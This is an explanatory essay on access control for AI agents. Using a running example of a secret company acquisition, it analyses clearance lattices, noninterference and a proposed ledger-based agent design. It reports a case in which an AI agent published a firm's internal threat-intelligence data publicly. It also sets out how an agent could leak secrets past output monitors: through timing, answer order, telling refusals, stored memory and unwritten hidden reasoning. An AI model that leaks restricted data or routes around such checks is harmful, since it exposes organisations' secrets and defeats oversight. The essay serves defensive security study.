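# Can an AI agent be prevented from modelling information it is not cleared to see?

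## What does it mean for an AI agent to be cleared for some information and not for other information?

Access control is the part of computer security that decides who may see or change which information. Its best-known formal schemes copy how governments protect secrets. Each person has a clearance level, each piece of information has a classification level, and people may read only information classified at or below their clearance. Some designs extend this scheme to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that read files, use software tools and act on a user's behalf. In the most ambitious of these designs, every fact and every reasoning step has a level, and the designers claim that the agent therefore cannot make, or even represent, an inference above its own level. The strength of this claim depends on what "cannot" covers and on what clearance can mean for a program,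 since clearance was developed for people.

### Clearance among people

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sorted US national security information into three levels by the harm that disclosure could do: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To see the information, a person needed a high enough clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, which meant the government had determined that they required that specific information for an authorised task. For information under exceptional threat, senior officials could set up special access programs, which admitted few people and imposed stricter conditions than were normal for that level. A compartment is a body of information closed off in this way, even to people whose clearance is high enough.

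The order also required anyone who paraphrased or summarised classified material to carry its markings forward to the new document. It let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together revealed an association that none of them revealed alone. Unlike carrying markings forward, which is clerical work, recognising such a compilation requires someone who can work out what the items reveal together.

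### A firm that is buying company Y

Suppose, as a running example, that a firm is secretly buying company Y. The firm has three access levels: 0 for all staff, 1 for managers and 2 for the deal team. Two facts have classification 0: bankers met the chief executive (a), and lawyers flew to the city where Y has its head office (b). A board memo (m) and the conclusion "we are buying Y" (d) have classification 2. An AI agent answers questions for an employee with clearance 0.

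OODA Loop's *The agent didn't leak anything. It just figured something out*, a brief on an opinion piece, describes nearly the same situation. An agent compares a banker's calendar with the legal team's, concludes that an unannounced transaction is under way, and mentions it in a briefing for someone who isn't cleared to know about it. The agent has permission to read every calendar and opens no confidential document. This scenario is hypothetical, but it doesn't require an unusual agent.

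### No reading up, no writing down

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave the clearance scheme a mathematical form that computers could enforce. Two rules carry most of the weight. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, states them for a subject s, which is a running program, and an object o, which is a container of information such as a file:

- No reading up: s may read o only if level(s) ≥ level(o).
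- No writing down: s may write to o only if level(s) ≤ level(o).

The second rule guards against programs that do more than their users know. Suppose a member of the deal team opens m in a text editor that someone outside the team supplied, and the editor secretly copies the memo into a file that all staff can read. The first rule does not prevent this, because the team member was allowed to read m. Ordinary file permissions do not prevent it either, because whoever makes a copy decides who may read it. Under the second rule, the editor runs at level 2 while it has m open, and anything it writes must be at level 2 or above.

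Sandhu says explicitly that the second rule applies to programs, not people. A person with a Secret clearance is trusted to write an unclassified letter without putting secrets in it, but a program is not, because it may contain hidden instructions. To write the letter on a computer, that person therefore logs in at the unclassified level, and the programs that run in that session cannot read anything secret.

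An AI agent belongs with the programs in this division, even though it may converse like a colleague, because nobody can certify by inspecting it that it will never pass something on, and it may follow instructions in text that it reads. The two rules therefore apply literally in the company-Y case. If the agent runs at level 0, it can answer the employee freely but can never open m. If it runs at level 2, it can open m but may not write to the employee at all, even to give the canteen's opening hours. The safe arrangement is to start a separate agent for each user at that user's level. This solution is blunt but good for files. Its drawback is that a single assistant with a memory of the whole firm's business, which many buyers want, cannot serve everyone.

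### Labels in a lattice

The two rules compare one program with one file. A program usually reads several files and mixes them, and the result also needs a label, a mark that records its level and travels with it. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) worked out what structure the labels must have for this to be consistent. There must be finitely many labels, and the relation "information may flow from A to B" must be a partial order. This means, among other things, that if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. There must be a lowest label, and any two labels must have a join, written ⊕, which is the lowest label at or above both. Labels that meet these conditions form a lattice, so any two also have a meet, written ⊗, which is the highest label at or below both.

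On the firm's ladder the join of two levels is the higher and the meet is the lower:

| Levels | Join (⊕) | Meet (⊗) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |

The join labels what comes out of a mixture. A summary that draws on a level-0 press release and on m gets level 2. The meet governs what may go to several readers at once: a message to a manager and an ordinary employee may contain only what both may see, so level 0. Denning puts the two together in a single condition on a process p that reads from a₁ to aₘ and writes to b₁ to bₙ, where each letter now stands for a label and the arrow for permitted flow:

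a₁ ⊕ … ⊕ aₘ → p → b₁ ⊗ … ⊗ bₙ

A process may read only information that is allowed to flow to its own level, and information at that level must be allowed to flow to the process's lowest-level output.

With compartments, a label consists of a level and a set of compartments. One label dominates another only if its level is at least as high and its set contains the other's, so some labels can't be ranked against each other. For example, neither Top Secret with compartment A nor Secret with compartment B dominates the other. Their join is Top Secret with both A and B. The number of possible labels grows fast as compartments are added, though institutions use few of them. Sandhu cites a lattice drawn from military practice whose four levels and eight compartments allow 1,024 labels, of which 21 were in use.

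The arithmetic is easy to automate, but the company-Y facts show a gap in it. The join of a and b is 0 ⊕ 0 = 0, yet the firm classifies d at 2. This is the inference problem, the possibility of deriving a restricted fact from facts that are each permitted, and a lattice alone does not solve it.

### Where an agent strains the scheme

People have begun to apply these labels to AI assistants. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects language models to a user's chat channels. The system gives every subject and object a rank, a set of compartments and a set of release restrictions, and uses the two Bell-LaPadula rules to decide which reads and writes to allow. Metere chose this model partly because comparing labels only requires comparing whole-number ranks and testing subsets, which is simple to verify. According to Metere, an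 assistant without labels can send health records or market-sensitive information to someone not cleared to see any of it without the host software raising an alarm.

Olejnik reports in *When your AI agent publishes internal data* that an OpenClaw agent published a well-structured assessment on Olejnik's public website and cited the source correctly. The agent apparently had access to a cybersecurity firm's internal threat-intelligence platform. The content was internal, but the agent handled it like any other information, and the vendor asked Olejnik to take it down.

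A label would probably have stopped that publication. But *enclawed* assumes a single user with the organisation's highest applicable clearance, and the company-Y agent has to serve someone with the lowest. That is harder because information reaches an agent by several routes, and only some of them resemble files with an owner.

Controlling what an agent can get through its tools is familiar. When the agent requests m from a document server, the server can check the agent's level and refuse. The prompt, meaning all the text the model has before it at a given moment, is harder to control because the surrounding software assembles it from many places. Denning allows the label of a container to rise with its contents. If m is in the prompt, then the prompt has level 2, and so does every answer the model produces from it, even one about the canteen's hours. Access rules treat a program whose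 workings are unknown as if anything it reads could reach anything it writes, and there is little reason to treat a language model differently. Information-flow control, which tracks labels through a computation and blocks forbidden outputs, tries to recover some of the usefulness lost this way.

Stored memory can carry restricted information into a later conversation. Suppose that the agent helps a member of the deal team on Monday and saves a note about Y's share price. The agent wrote the note itself, so no human author marked it with a level. Unless the note inherited level 2 when the agent wrote it, a harmless question from the level-0 employee on Tuesday can bring it back into the prompt.

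The scheme can barely be applied to parametric knowledge, which is what training has stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. If the firm trained the model on its own archive, including m, the weights would contain no separate object that anyone could label. The lattice would permit only one label for the whole model, the join of everything in the training data, and then nobody below level 2 could use it. Leaving m out of the training data avoids this problem. But the weights would still contain the knowledge that companies about to buy another company tend to send bankers and lawyers ahead, which connects a and b to d. This is ordinary business knowledge that nobody owns or could sensibly classify.

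### Four senses of "prevented"

Given all these routes, a promise that the agent "cannot have" d could mean any of four things.

Preventing disclosure means keeping the agent from revealing d to the employee, whatever the agent has read or concluded. This is the least demanding requirement, because a guard only has to check the agent's output.

Preventing access means the agent never reads the restricted material, m. This is harder than preventing disclosure because someone must secure every source the agent could get it from, including memory and training data as well as the file server.

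Preventing derivation means keeping the agent from working out d. This is harder than preventing access because the agent may be able to work out d from a and b, which it is allowed to read, so file permissions would not stop it.

Preventing representation means ensuring that the agent has no internal state that stands for d. This is harder still because such a state could exist without any written reasoning step and without showing in any answer, so even checking for success would require some way of looking inside the model.

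The tasks are ordered by difficulty, but success at a harder one does not always mean success at the easier ones. For example, an agent that never reads m can still derive d and announce it. Even an agent with no internal representation of d could list a and b next to each other in a weekly summary, and the employee would infer d from them.

### Noninterference

Bell-LaPadula regulates reading and writing, but a program can obey both rules and still leak information. Sandhu gives the standard example, in which a Secret program either fills much of the computer's memory or leaves it free, and an unclassified program checks how much is available. Each change passes a signal, with no file involved. Engineers call these routes covert channels, and they can carry several million bits per second where nobody has worked to narrow them. Relabelling a file can also leak information. If a level-2 program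 raises a level-0 file to level 2, ordinary staff can no longer see the file and can notice that it has gone.

What the rules lack is a definition of the thing they are supposed to achieve. Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, a set of lecture slides, makes this criticism: the model describes mechanisms that prevent illegal flow without giving the meaning of "no illegal flow". Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer supplied a definition in 1982 and called it noninterference. In its simplest form it compares two runs of the same system. Let x be everything that comes in at level 0, let h and h′ be any two versions of the secret input, and let Out₀ be everything that an observer at level 0 can see. The system has the property if

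Out₀(x, h) = Out₀(x, h′) for every x, h and h′.

Replacing the secret with a different one must not change anything the uncleared observer sees. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the natural reading for such a model is that the probabilities of its possible answers must stay the same.

The test for the company-Y agent is to replace m with a memo that omits the purchase, ask the agent the same questions in the role of the level-0 employee, and compare the results. Any difference is a failure, even if the agent asserts the same things in both cases. For example, if the agent declines to discuss Y when the memo describes a purchase but discusses Y when it does not, the refusal reveals the secret. Denning had already found the same pattern in ordinary programs. Suppose b starts at a nonzero value and a program runs the instruction "if a = 0 then set b to 0". A reader who later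 sees that b has not changed learns that a was not 0, although the program copied nothing. In practice, the strictness of the test depends on what Out₀ includes. If Out₀ excludes timing but the employee can time the answers, the agent can pass the test and still reveal information by replying more slowly when m is present.

Noninterference is thus a demanding standard, but it restricts only disclosure. An agent could read m and represent d in full and still satisfy it, as long as this affected nothing visible at level 0. The standard also protects only the secret input. Facts a and b belong to x, which stays fixed while m changes. Suppose an agent that has never read m infers the deal from a and b alone and tells the employee "we are buying Y". It would give the same answer whatever m contained, so it satisfies noninterference with respect to m even though it has told the employee about the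 deal.

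## What would an agent look like that cannot carry out restricted inferences by design?

To keep an agent from inferring the purchase of Y from facts that a level-0 employee may see, a design has to control the agent's reasoning as well as its reading and writing. *On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents* (Wright, 2025) proposes such a design in unusual detail. Its agent, called a Merkle Automaton, is a rule-following program that encrypts its stored facts and records every step on a public ledger.

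Wright makes the claim about clearance in an appendix, using the term "clearance propagation" for a rule that gives a chain of reasoning the highest level found anywhere along it. An agent without that level is "unable to execute or even symbolically model" the inference. Wright means that the agent cannot derive the conclusion and, presumably, that it cannot represent the inference. These are the two hardest of the four guarantees, and Wright asserts them without proof. Wright also reports no implementation or experiment, so readers can test the claim only by working through the construction.

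### Facts on a ledger

Wright stores facts as encrypted fragments and records hashes of them on a blockchain, a public record that many computers copy and nobody can alter unnoticed. A hash is a short string that a program computes from data of any length. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. The program hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Once the root is published, nobody can change an item without the root no longer matching. To prove later that an item was in the tree, someone needs only the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, which is three hashes for a tree of eight items.

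The method is well established and uses few resources. Browsers rely on logs of this kind to check websites' certificates. *Right to History* (2026) applies such logs to the actions AI agents take on a computer. It cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

Wright attaches such a record to a textbook machine, the deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states Q, an input alphabet Σ, a start state q₀, a set of accepting states F, and a transition function δ that fixes the next state for every combination of state and input. Wright's complaint is that this machine keeps no history, since its present state doesn't show how it got there. The Merkle Automaton therefore adds a set of outputs O and a sequence of Merkle trees ℳ:

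(Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F, O, ℳ)

At each transition the system builds a tree over the hashes of the outputs and puts the root into a blockchain transaction.

None of these seven components is a clearance level, and δ does not depend on the ledger. The machine therefore takes the same steps with or without the ledger. Wright defines a "verifiable language" as the set of inputs that lead to an accepting state and also have a valid record. If the system records every transition faithfully, this is the same set of inputs that the ordinary machine accepts. If the ordinary machine would conclude from the bankers' meeting (a) and the lawyers' flight (b) that the firm is buying Y (d), the Merkle Automaton would conclude it too and leave permanent evidence of having done so. That evidence would be useful to an investigator, but it doesn't prevent the inference in any of the four senses.

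The ledger can even help someone uncover a secret, because in the construction as Wright describes it, each leaf of the tree is just the hash of an output, with nothing random mixed in. Suppose the agent tells the deal team "we are buying Y". An employee who suspects this and gets hold of the leaf can hash the same sentence and check whether the two match. A symbolic system makes the guess easier because it writes every statement in a fixed format. Adding a random number to each output before hashing, a standard precaution, would fix this.

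### Reasoning as a path through a graph

The facts form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that arrows lead from facts to other facts and never run in a circle. The agent can add to this graph but never delete from it. Reasoning, for Wright, consists of following the arrows. The propagation rule then gives a path from v₀ to vₙ the level

level(v₀ → … → vₙ) = max(level(v₀), …, level(vₙ)).

On the firm's ladder this is Denning's join, so an agent with clearance 0 may not follow a path that runs through the board memo (m). It also may not follow a path from a and b to d, if d is already in the graph and somebody has marked it 2. If d is not in the graph yet, the inference problem returns, because no label stops the agent from inferring d from a and b.

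A second rule governs outputs. In Wright's prose, every output must follow logically from verified fragments. Let f₁ to fₙ be the fragments, φ the output, and ⊨ the relation that holds when the right-hand side must be true if the left-hand side is. The prose then requires

{f₁, …, fₙ} ⊨ φ.

Wright's formula reverses this to φ ⊨ fᵢ, so that the output must imply the fragment. "Bankers met the chief executive, lawyers flew to the city, and we are buying Z" implies both a and b, so it passes the printed test even if the firm is not buying Z. The harmless "bankers met the chief executive or lawyers flew to the city" fails because it implies neither a nor b. Wright says that agents of this kind "cannot fabricate", so the printed formula is almost certainly a slip, and the version in the prose is the one worth testing.

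Even that version checks only what the agent outputs. Suppose an agent has read m but may output only statements that follow from level-0 facts. Asked for the week's news, it lists the bankers and lawyers first when m describes a purchase, and the canteen's hours first when m does not. Every sentence is true and permitted, but an employee who has noticed the pattern can tell from the order whether m describes a purchase. So a rule on outputs does not stop the agent from deriving or representing d while producing an answer, and it does not fully prevent disclosure either.

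To control the intermediate steps, Wright also limits the agent to listed inference rules and a subgraph, and requires traces with its outputs. A trace proves that there is a valid route from the premises to the output, but it can't prove that the agent computed nothing else unless the recorded transitions are all the computation that takes place. That could well be true of a small automaton, because someone can read the whole program. Preventing restricted inferences then depends on which facts the automaton can open, which Wright controls with cryptography.

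### What the level in the key does

Two parties who have never met can agree on a secret over a public line by a method called Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each has a private number and a public one, and each combines their own private number with the other's public one. Both arrive at the same shared secret, S, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute. Wright uses the elliptic-curve version of this exchange, ECDH, and turns S into encryption keys with a standard function, HKDF:

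K(level) = HKDF(S, context, level)

Krawczyk and Eronen (2010), in *HMAC-based Extract-and-Expand Key Derivation Function (HKDF)*, define the function in two stages, both of which use HMAC, a hash that takes a key. The first stage condenses S into a pseudorandom key, PRK, with the help of an optional "salt", a random value that needn't be secret. The second stage expands PRK into as many bytes as the application needs. The first block of output is

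T(1) = HMAC(PRK, info | 0x01),

where the bar joins strings end to end and 0x01 is a counter. The info field is where Wright's level would go. Krawczyk and Eronen give protocol numbers and user identities as typical contents, and explain that the field ties a key to its context, so that two applications which start from the same secret don't end up with the same key.

The field is therefore a tag. HKDF does not check who is entitled to run it. Someone who holds S and has derived K(0) by entering level 0 can derive K(2) by entering 2 instead. The tag does protect against someone who holds K(0) but not S, because they cannot feasibly derive K(2) from K(0). But that protection requires someone else to keep S and hand out only the keys for the right levels.

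Both parties to a Diffie-Hellman exchange compute the shared secret S, so neither fits that description. In Wright's design the agent is a party to every shared secret, so the encryption doesn't restrict it. The encryption does stop outsiders, since neither a thief who copies the database nor the company that hosts it can read the contents. It can also stop users from reading each other's data. If the employee and the deal team each have their own shared secret with the agent, the employee's secret won't open the deal team's fragments. That protection comes entirely from the separate secrets, not from the tag.

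Cryptographers solved the underlying problem decades ago with key assignment schemes, which Akl and Taylor first described in 1983. In such a scheme, a trusted centre gives each person a single key from which they can derive the other keys they are entitled to (*On the Use of Key Assignment Schemes in Authentication Protocols*, 2013). *Practical and Efficient Cryptographic Enforcement of Interval-Based Access Control Policies* (Crampton, 2010) sets out a simple construction. Every label x has a key κ(x), and wherever x is above y, the centre publishes κ(y) encrypted with κ(x). For the firm, it would publish κ(1) encrypted with κ(2), and κ(0) encrypted with κ(1). A member of the deal team holds κ(2) and uses it to decrypt κ(1), which in turn decrypts κ(0). A manager holds κ(1), so can derive κ(0) but not κ(2). The construction also works for compartments, because it needs only a partial order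 of labels.

| Someone who holds | can compute |
|---|---|
| S, in Wright's scheme | K(0), K(1) and K(2) |
| K(0) only | K(0) |
| K(2) only | K(2) |
| κ(0), in a key assignment scheme | κ(0) |
| κ(1) | κ(0) and κ(1) |
| κ(2) | κ(0), κ(1) and κ(2) |

Crampton calls such a scheme secure if no set of users, even by pooling what they have, can derive a key that none of them is authorised to hold. Wright's scheme could meet that condition only if users never held S.

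Wright also says that no level's key is supposed to open another level, yet people with higher clearance may read what is below them. Both can hold if a member of the deal team receives K(0), K(1) and K(2) separately, an option that Crampton mentions and calls trivial. Someone again has to hand out the keys. Wright adds a separate check in which users could prove that their clearance is high enough by zero-knowledge proof, a technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But Wright doesn't name who issues the credentials behind the proof, and HKDF produces the same output whether or not anyone has run the check.

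The design would work if the agent's program were fixed and correctly called HKDF with only the current user's level. The protection would then come from the program's correctness, as in ordinary access control, and the encryption would add only secure storage.

A better repair is to move S into a separate key server that gives a session for a level-0 employee only K(0). Cryptography would then restrict the agent itself, which could not read m in that session whatever it tried. This fully prevents access, but it is the familiar arrangement of running a separate agent for each user at that user's level, and it has the same drawback.

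### What a purely symbolic reasoner would secure

If a key server is in place and the agent computes only by the listed rules, part of Wright's claim can be proved. Let F be the set of fragments that a session can decrypt and R the list of rules. The closure of F under R is F together with everything that can be derived from it by applying the rules repeatedly. The session starts with members of the closure, and applying a rule to members yields only other members. So if d isn't in the closure, no question or trick from the employee can make the agent derive it.

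That is a strong guarantee, and nobody can give one like it for a human employee. If the rules only combine a finite stock of names and properties, the closure is also finite, so the firm can compute all of it and check for d before putting the agent to work. Because m never enters the calculation, a level-0 session also satisfies noninterference with respect to m, at least if level-2 activity doesn't show up on the ledger or in response times.

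How much protection this gives depends on the list of rules. Suppose that F contains a and b, and R contains only rules about dates and meeting rooms. Then the agent cannot derive d. If someone adds the rule "a company is about to be bought if its chief executive meets bankers while lawyers visit its head office", then d is in the closure at level 0 and the encryption makes no difference. To get the guarantee, the firm has to decide in advance everything the agent may conclude. Leaving out rules like this one also makes the agent less useful, since an agent without any knowledge of how business works can't do much for its user.

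The other part of Wright's claim, that the agent cannot even symbolically model a restricted inference, doesn't follow. Suppose the employee asks "are we buying Y?". To look for a proof, the program must first turn the question into a formula, which is d. The agent then holds d as an unproved sentence and can work out what would follow if d were true. To be unable to form d, the program would need a vocabulary that can't express it, and encrypting facts and limiting rules don't change the vocabulary. The repaired construction therefore prevents the agent from accessing m and from deriving anything outside the closure, but the agent can still represent sentences it can't derive.

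The guarantee also covers only inferences made after the facts are in symbolic form. Entries in a banker's calendar, such as "lunch w/ PK re Thursday", must first be translated. If a language model translates them, it may draw the forbidden conclusion before the automaton starts and output a fragment that reads "acquisition talks, Y". That fragment might well be labelled level 0, because it came from a level-0 calendar.

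*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a proposal for agents with long-term memory, makes much narrower claims for similar machinery. Its guarantees cover only an agent's declared claims about its own past, on output channels that a checking component controls, and it assumes that no other channels exist. It presents Merkle graphs as one of several ways to keep accepted records in order and ensure that each reference leads to a fixed version. The accompanying software checks structured claims but does not extract claims from ordinary language. Because the guarantee covers only what the agent asserts, it is a safeguard on disclosure and does not limit what the agent infers.

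### Why the guarantee does not carry over to a neural network

Wright argues that a reliable architecture must "reject gradient-trained stochastic embeddings as the core epistemic mechanism", which excludes neural networks, including today's language models, from the part of the agent that reasons. Wright's stated reason is that these models drift. After further training, the same question can get a different answer, and nobody can trace either answer back to a fixed set of facts.

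The first half of this complaint is easy to fix. A developer can freeze the weights and remove the randomness from word choice, so that the same question always gets the same answer, and can even publish a hash of the model on a blockchain. The second half is harder to fix and matters more for clearance. A hash identifies the model but doesn't show which facts an answer drew on or what steps led to it. The closure argument needs a list of premises and a list of rules, and nobody has either list for a trained network.

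There is also direct evidence that language models take reasoning steps that they never write down. Researchers study this with questions that need several facts in a row. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) defines each fact as a relation r that leads from one entity to the next, so that a question with two steps has the form

e₁ = r₀(e₀), e₂ = r₁(e₁).

The entity in the middle, e₁, is the bridge. Suppose the firm calls its purchase Project Larch, and someone asks who the chief executive of Project Larch's target is. The bridge is Y, and the fact that connects it to the project has classification 2. A symbolic agent at level 0 can't complete the first step because it can't decrypt that fact. A language model that learned the fact in training may give the executive's name without ever mentioning Y.

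*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, describes models that carry out such steps entirely in their hidden states, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Even for a single-step question, the model seems to work in several stages, first enriching its representation of the subject and then extracting the requested attribute in later layers. A trace of the model's outputs does not record any of this computation. A rule that each written sentence must follow from permitted facts would not prevent it either, because the model has done the work before it writes.

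*Layer-Order Inversion* points out that it is unclear whether models break a question into single facts or store the combined relation, here "chief executive of the target", as one piece. Wright's propagation rule is hard to apply in either case, because Y has no label if it appears in the hidden states as a bridge, and a stored combined relation has no intermediate node to attach a level to.

Much of this evidence concerns the recall of simple facts, which is a different task from inferring an acquisition from a week of calendar entries. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that hidden reasoning was less pronounced on harder problems and that memorised answers explained part of it. A model may therefore still need to write out a difficult inference, where a monitor could catch it. But hidden reasoning remained evident in widely used languages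 after the study accounted for memorisation, and it increased with model size, so the need to write out inferences is a poor basis for guaranteeing that an agent cannot make restricted ones.

One compromise would be to let a language model propose statements and have a symbolic checker accept or reject them. Wright's companion work, *Beyond Prediction*, presents a similar design. *The Epistemic Suite* (2025) describes that work's aim as combining the fluency of language models with the rigour of rules and a verifiable ledger, and calls the wider line of research ambitious. The Merkle Automaton appears to have drawn no direct reply so far. In such a hybrid, the closure argument applies only to the checker and the statements it accepts. If the language model has read a and b, it may have concluded d before it proposes anything, and the checker can only stop d from being passed on.

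## How is the clearance of a conclusion worked out from its premises?

If a firm can list the facts and rules open to a session, it can compute everything the session could derive and check whether that includes "we are buying Y" (d). Repeating this for every conclusion and every clearance is laborious, so computer scientists have looked for ways to calculate a conclusion's level directly from the levels of its premises. This is simple when a conclusion has only one derivation, but most have several, which makes the calculation harder.

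### One derivation

Denning gives the result of any computation the join of its inputs' labels. If a program computes f from a₁ to aₙ, then

level(f(a₁, …, aₙ)) = level(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ level(aₙ),

whatever f is. A derivation is a computation of this kind, with premises as inputs and a conclusion as output. Intermediate steps make no difference: the firm can label each interim conclusion as it arises, and the last one has the same level as if someone had joined all the premises at once. Levels can only rise along the way, which becomes a nuisance in agents that work for a long time.

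The inputs also include whatever made the program take the step. Denning describes an abstract machine by Fenton in which the running program has a label of its own, p. When the program reaches a branch that depends on a condition c, p rises to p ⊕ c, and it drops back when the branch ends. The machine writes a result to b only if

a₁ ⊕ … ⊕ aₙ ⊕ p → b.

Suppose an agent reads the board memo (m) and, because m mentions Y, searches the calendars for signs of a deal. It finds that bankers met the chief executive (a) and that lawyers flew to Y's city (b). Both facts have level 0, but m prompted the search, so the agent's conclusion, d, has level 2. Another agent, which has never opened m, might compare the same calendars while preparing a weekly summary and reach d at level 0. Denning's label depends on how a program arrived at d, so the same sentence can have two different labels.

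### Several derivations

Anyone who wants to keep d secret has to worry about the easiest way to reach it. Let D₁ to Dₙ be the derivations of d, each one a set of premises that is sufficient and contains nothing superfluous. On an ordered ladder of levels, the lowest clearance that suffices to reach d is

need(d) = minᵢ max { level(p) : p ∈ Dᵢ }.

The maximum is there because a person needs every premise of a derivation, and the minimum because one derivation is enough.

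In the company-Y case there are two. One consists of m alone. The other consists of a, b and the rule that such visits by bankers and lawyers mean a purchase is coming (r). A rule counts as a premise like any other, and r has level 0 because it is ordinary business knowledge. So

need(d) = min(2, max(0, 0, 0)) = 0.

An employee with clearance 0 can derive d, although the firm classifies it at 2. Classifying the rule r at 2 would change the clearance worked out for d, but it would help only against a program that has no other source for the rule, and most office workers already know it.

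That leaves the levels of a and b:

| Level of a | Level of b | Level through m | Level through a and b | need(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Raising b to level 1 stops ordinary staff from working out the deal, but every manager still can, even if a is also raised to level 1. To stop the managers too, the firm has to raise a or b to level 2, which hides a fact that is harmless by itself from everyone below that level. If the firm raises b, then when a colleague needs a signature, an assistant running at level 0 can no longer tell them that the lawyers are out of town.

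This gets harder with more clues. Suppose the travel desk booked ten hotel rooms near Y's head office (h), also at level 0, and a and h together point to the deal as clearly as a and b do. Raising b alone no longer hides the deal, because a and h still point to it. The firm must raise either a, or both b and h. In general, it has to raise at least one premise from every derivation, so it has to know every derivation.

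### Labels on an ontology

*Context-Dependent Views to Axioms and Consequences of Semantic Web Ontologies*, by Baader, Knechtel and Peñaloza, extends the calculation from ladders to lattices. In computer science, an ontology is a finite set of formal statements, called axioms, about what kinds of things exist and how they relate. A program called a reasoner derives consequences from the axioms. Baader and colleagues keep one large ontology for all users and label each axiom. They then compute a single label for each consequence. Comparing this label with a user's label shows whether the consequence follows from the axioms that the user may see.

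Their order runs the opposite way from clearances. A user with label ℓ sees the axioms

O≥ℓ = {a ∈ O | lab(a) ≥ ℓ},

so a user with a lower label sees more. In their notation a minimal derivation gets the meet of its axioms' labels, and a consequence gets the join of the results over all its minimal derivations. Turned the right way up for clearances, with S₁ to Sₙ as the minimal derivations of c, the formula becomes

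need(c) = ⊗ᵢ ⊕ { level(p) : p ∈ Sᵢ }.

The join now applies within a derivation and the meet across derivations. On a ladder, this is the minimum of the maxima.

The running example is set in an online marketplace for software services. One service, an ecological value calculator, is both an EU ecological service and a high-performance service. Services of either kind have few customers and earn low profits, and either of those is a reason for a price increase. The conclusion "the calculator's price will go up" therefore has four derivations, one for each combination of service kind and reason. With the labels in the example, only development engineers and customer service staff can derive it.

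Knechtel (2010), in *Access Restrictions to and with Description Logic Web Ontologies*, also proves a version of the formula that starts from the defender's side. Call a set of premises a blocking set if removing it would destroy every derivation and no smaller part of it would. On a ladder,

need(d) = max over blocking sets B of min { level(p) : p ∈ B }.

If b has level 1 and everyone knows r, the blocking sets that matter are {m, a}, with minimum level 0, and {m, b}, with minimum level 1. The larger of these minimums is 1, as in the table. This version is useful for a firm that thinks in terms of what it must withhold.

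Compartments cause a problem that ladders don't. Suppose that a bankers' invoice in the Finance compartment proves the deal, and so does a draft contract in the Legal compartment. The meet of {Finance} and {Legal} is the empty set, so the formula wrongly implies that a person with no compartments can derive d, even though they can open neither document. Baader and colleagues avoid this error by requiring user labels to be join prime, which rules out any label that appears sufficient only because the formula has merged several derivations. In this example, it rules out the label of an employee with no compartments, who is the person the firm is worried about. The firm could instead list every minimal label that suffices, here {Finance} and {Legal}, and compare each user's label with every entry. Baader and colleagues also define these minimal labels, which they call margins, but there can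 be exponentially many.

### What the calculation costs

Listing every derivation of a conclusion takes a long time, and much of the work is unnecessary. Once the program has found a derivation at level 1, it can ignore any other that needs level 1 or higher. Baader and colleagues built this shortcut into a search that follows labels and skips derivations that can't change the answer. For ladders, they use binary search instead, which doesn't look for derivations. The program picks a level in the middle and uses the reasoner to test whether d follows from what people at that level can see. If it does, the program tries a lower level, and otherwise a higher one. Six levels take at most three such tests.

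The methods were tested on an ordinary PC with two ontologies. SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary, had 379,704 axioms and more than five million consequences of the form "every X is a Y". The tests used a sample of 27,477 of these consequences. The other ontology described mechanical engineering solutions and had 3,176 axioms and 716 consequences.

| Consequences | Slower method | Faster method |
|---|---|---|
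| 21,001 from SNOMED CT with fewer than 10 derivations | 50 minutes (listing all derivations) | 1.5 minutes (following labels) |
| 6,476 from SNOMED CT with 10 or more derivations | 2.5 hours (listing, stopped after about 10) | 58 seconds (following labels) |
| 27,477 from SNOMED CT, on a ladder | 130 seconds (following labels) | 77 seconds (binary search) |
| 716 from the engineering ontology, on a ladder | 134 seconds (following labels) | 69 seconds (binary search) |

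These are good results for ontologies of that size, with two qualifications. First, the program had extracted in advance the small part of SNOMED CT that could bear on each sampled concept, which averaged 53 axioms and never exceeded 146. A firm's facts are harder to separate than medical definitions, because even a fact about bankers' lunches could bear on almost anything the firm does. Second, Baader and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so the tests measure speed but not how well labels chosen by a security officer would protect real secrets.

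In the second row, 100 of the 6,476 labels were wrong because the program stopped listing derivations early and missed some that would have let in more users. Baader and colleagues regard this as an overly strict policy, since they want to give users everything that follows from what they may see. For a firm guarding a secret, the same error is dangerous, because more users can derive d than its label shows.

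The main alternative to labelling consequences is to compute them separately for each group of users. Baader and colleagues estimate that labelling all of SNOMED CT's consequences with a ladder of clearance levels takes about as much computation as 13 of these separate runs. A firm with three levels would do better to make three runs and compare the results with its classifications.

### Who can derive a conclusion and who may

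A level that comes from propagation is a fact about derivations: it tells the firm who can reach d. The classification is a decision, and it settles who may know d. The firm has an inference problem with d whenever

need(d) < classification(d),

and in the company-Y case 0 < 2. Knechtel calls a labelling inference-proof if no consequence has a stricter label than the combined premises of any of its derivations. The firm's labelling fails this test.

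Knechtel shows that a labelling is inference-proof if each consequence gets the level that propagation computes. For company Y, this would lower d from 2 to 0 and publish the deal to all staff. That is reasonable for a marketplace that wants consistent views of its own catalogue. In a system that guards secrets, a program that overwrites classifications with computed levels would declassify the conclusions that need attention. The firm should keep both the assigned and computed levels and treat any difference between them as a warning.

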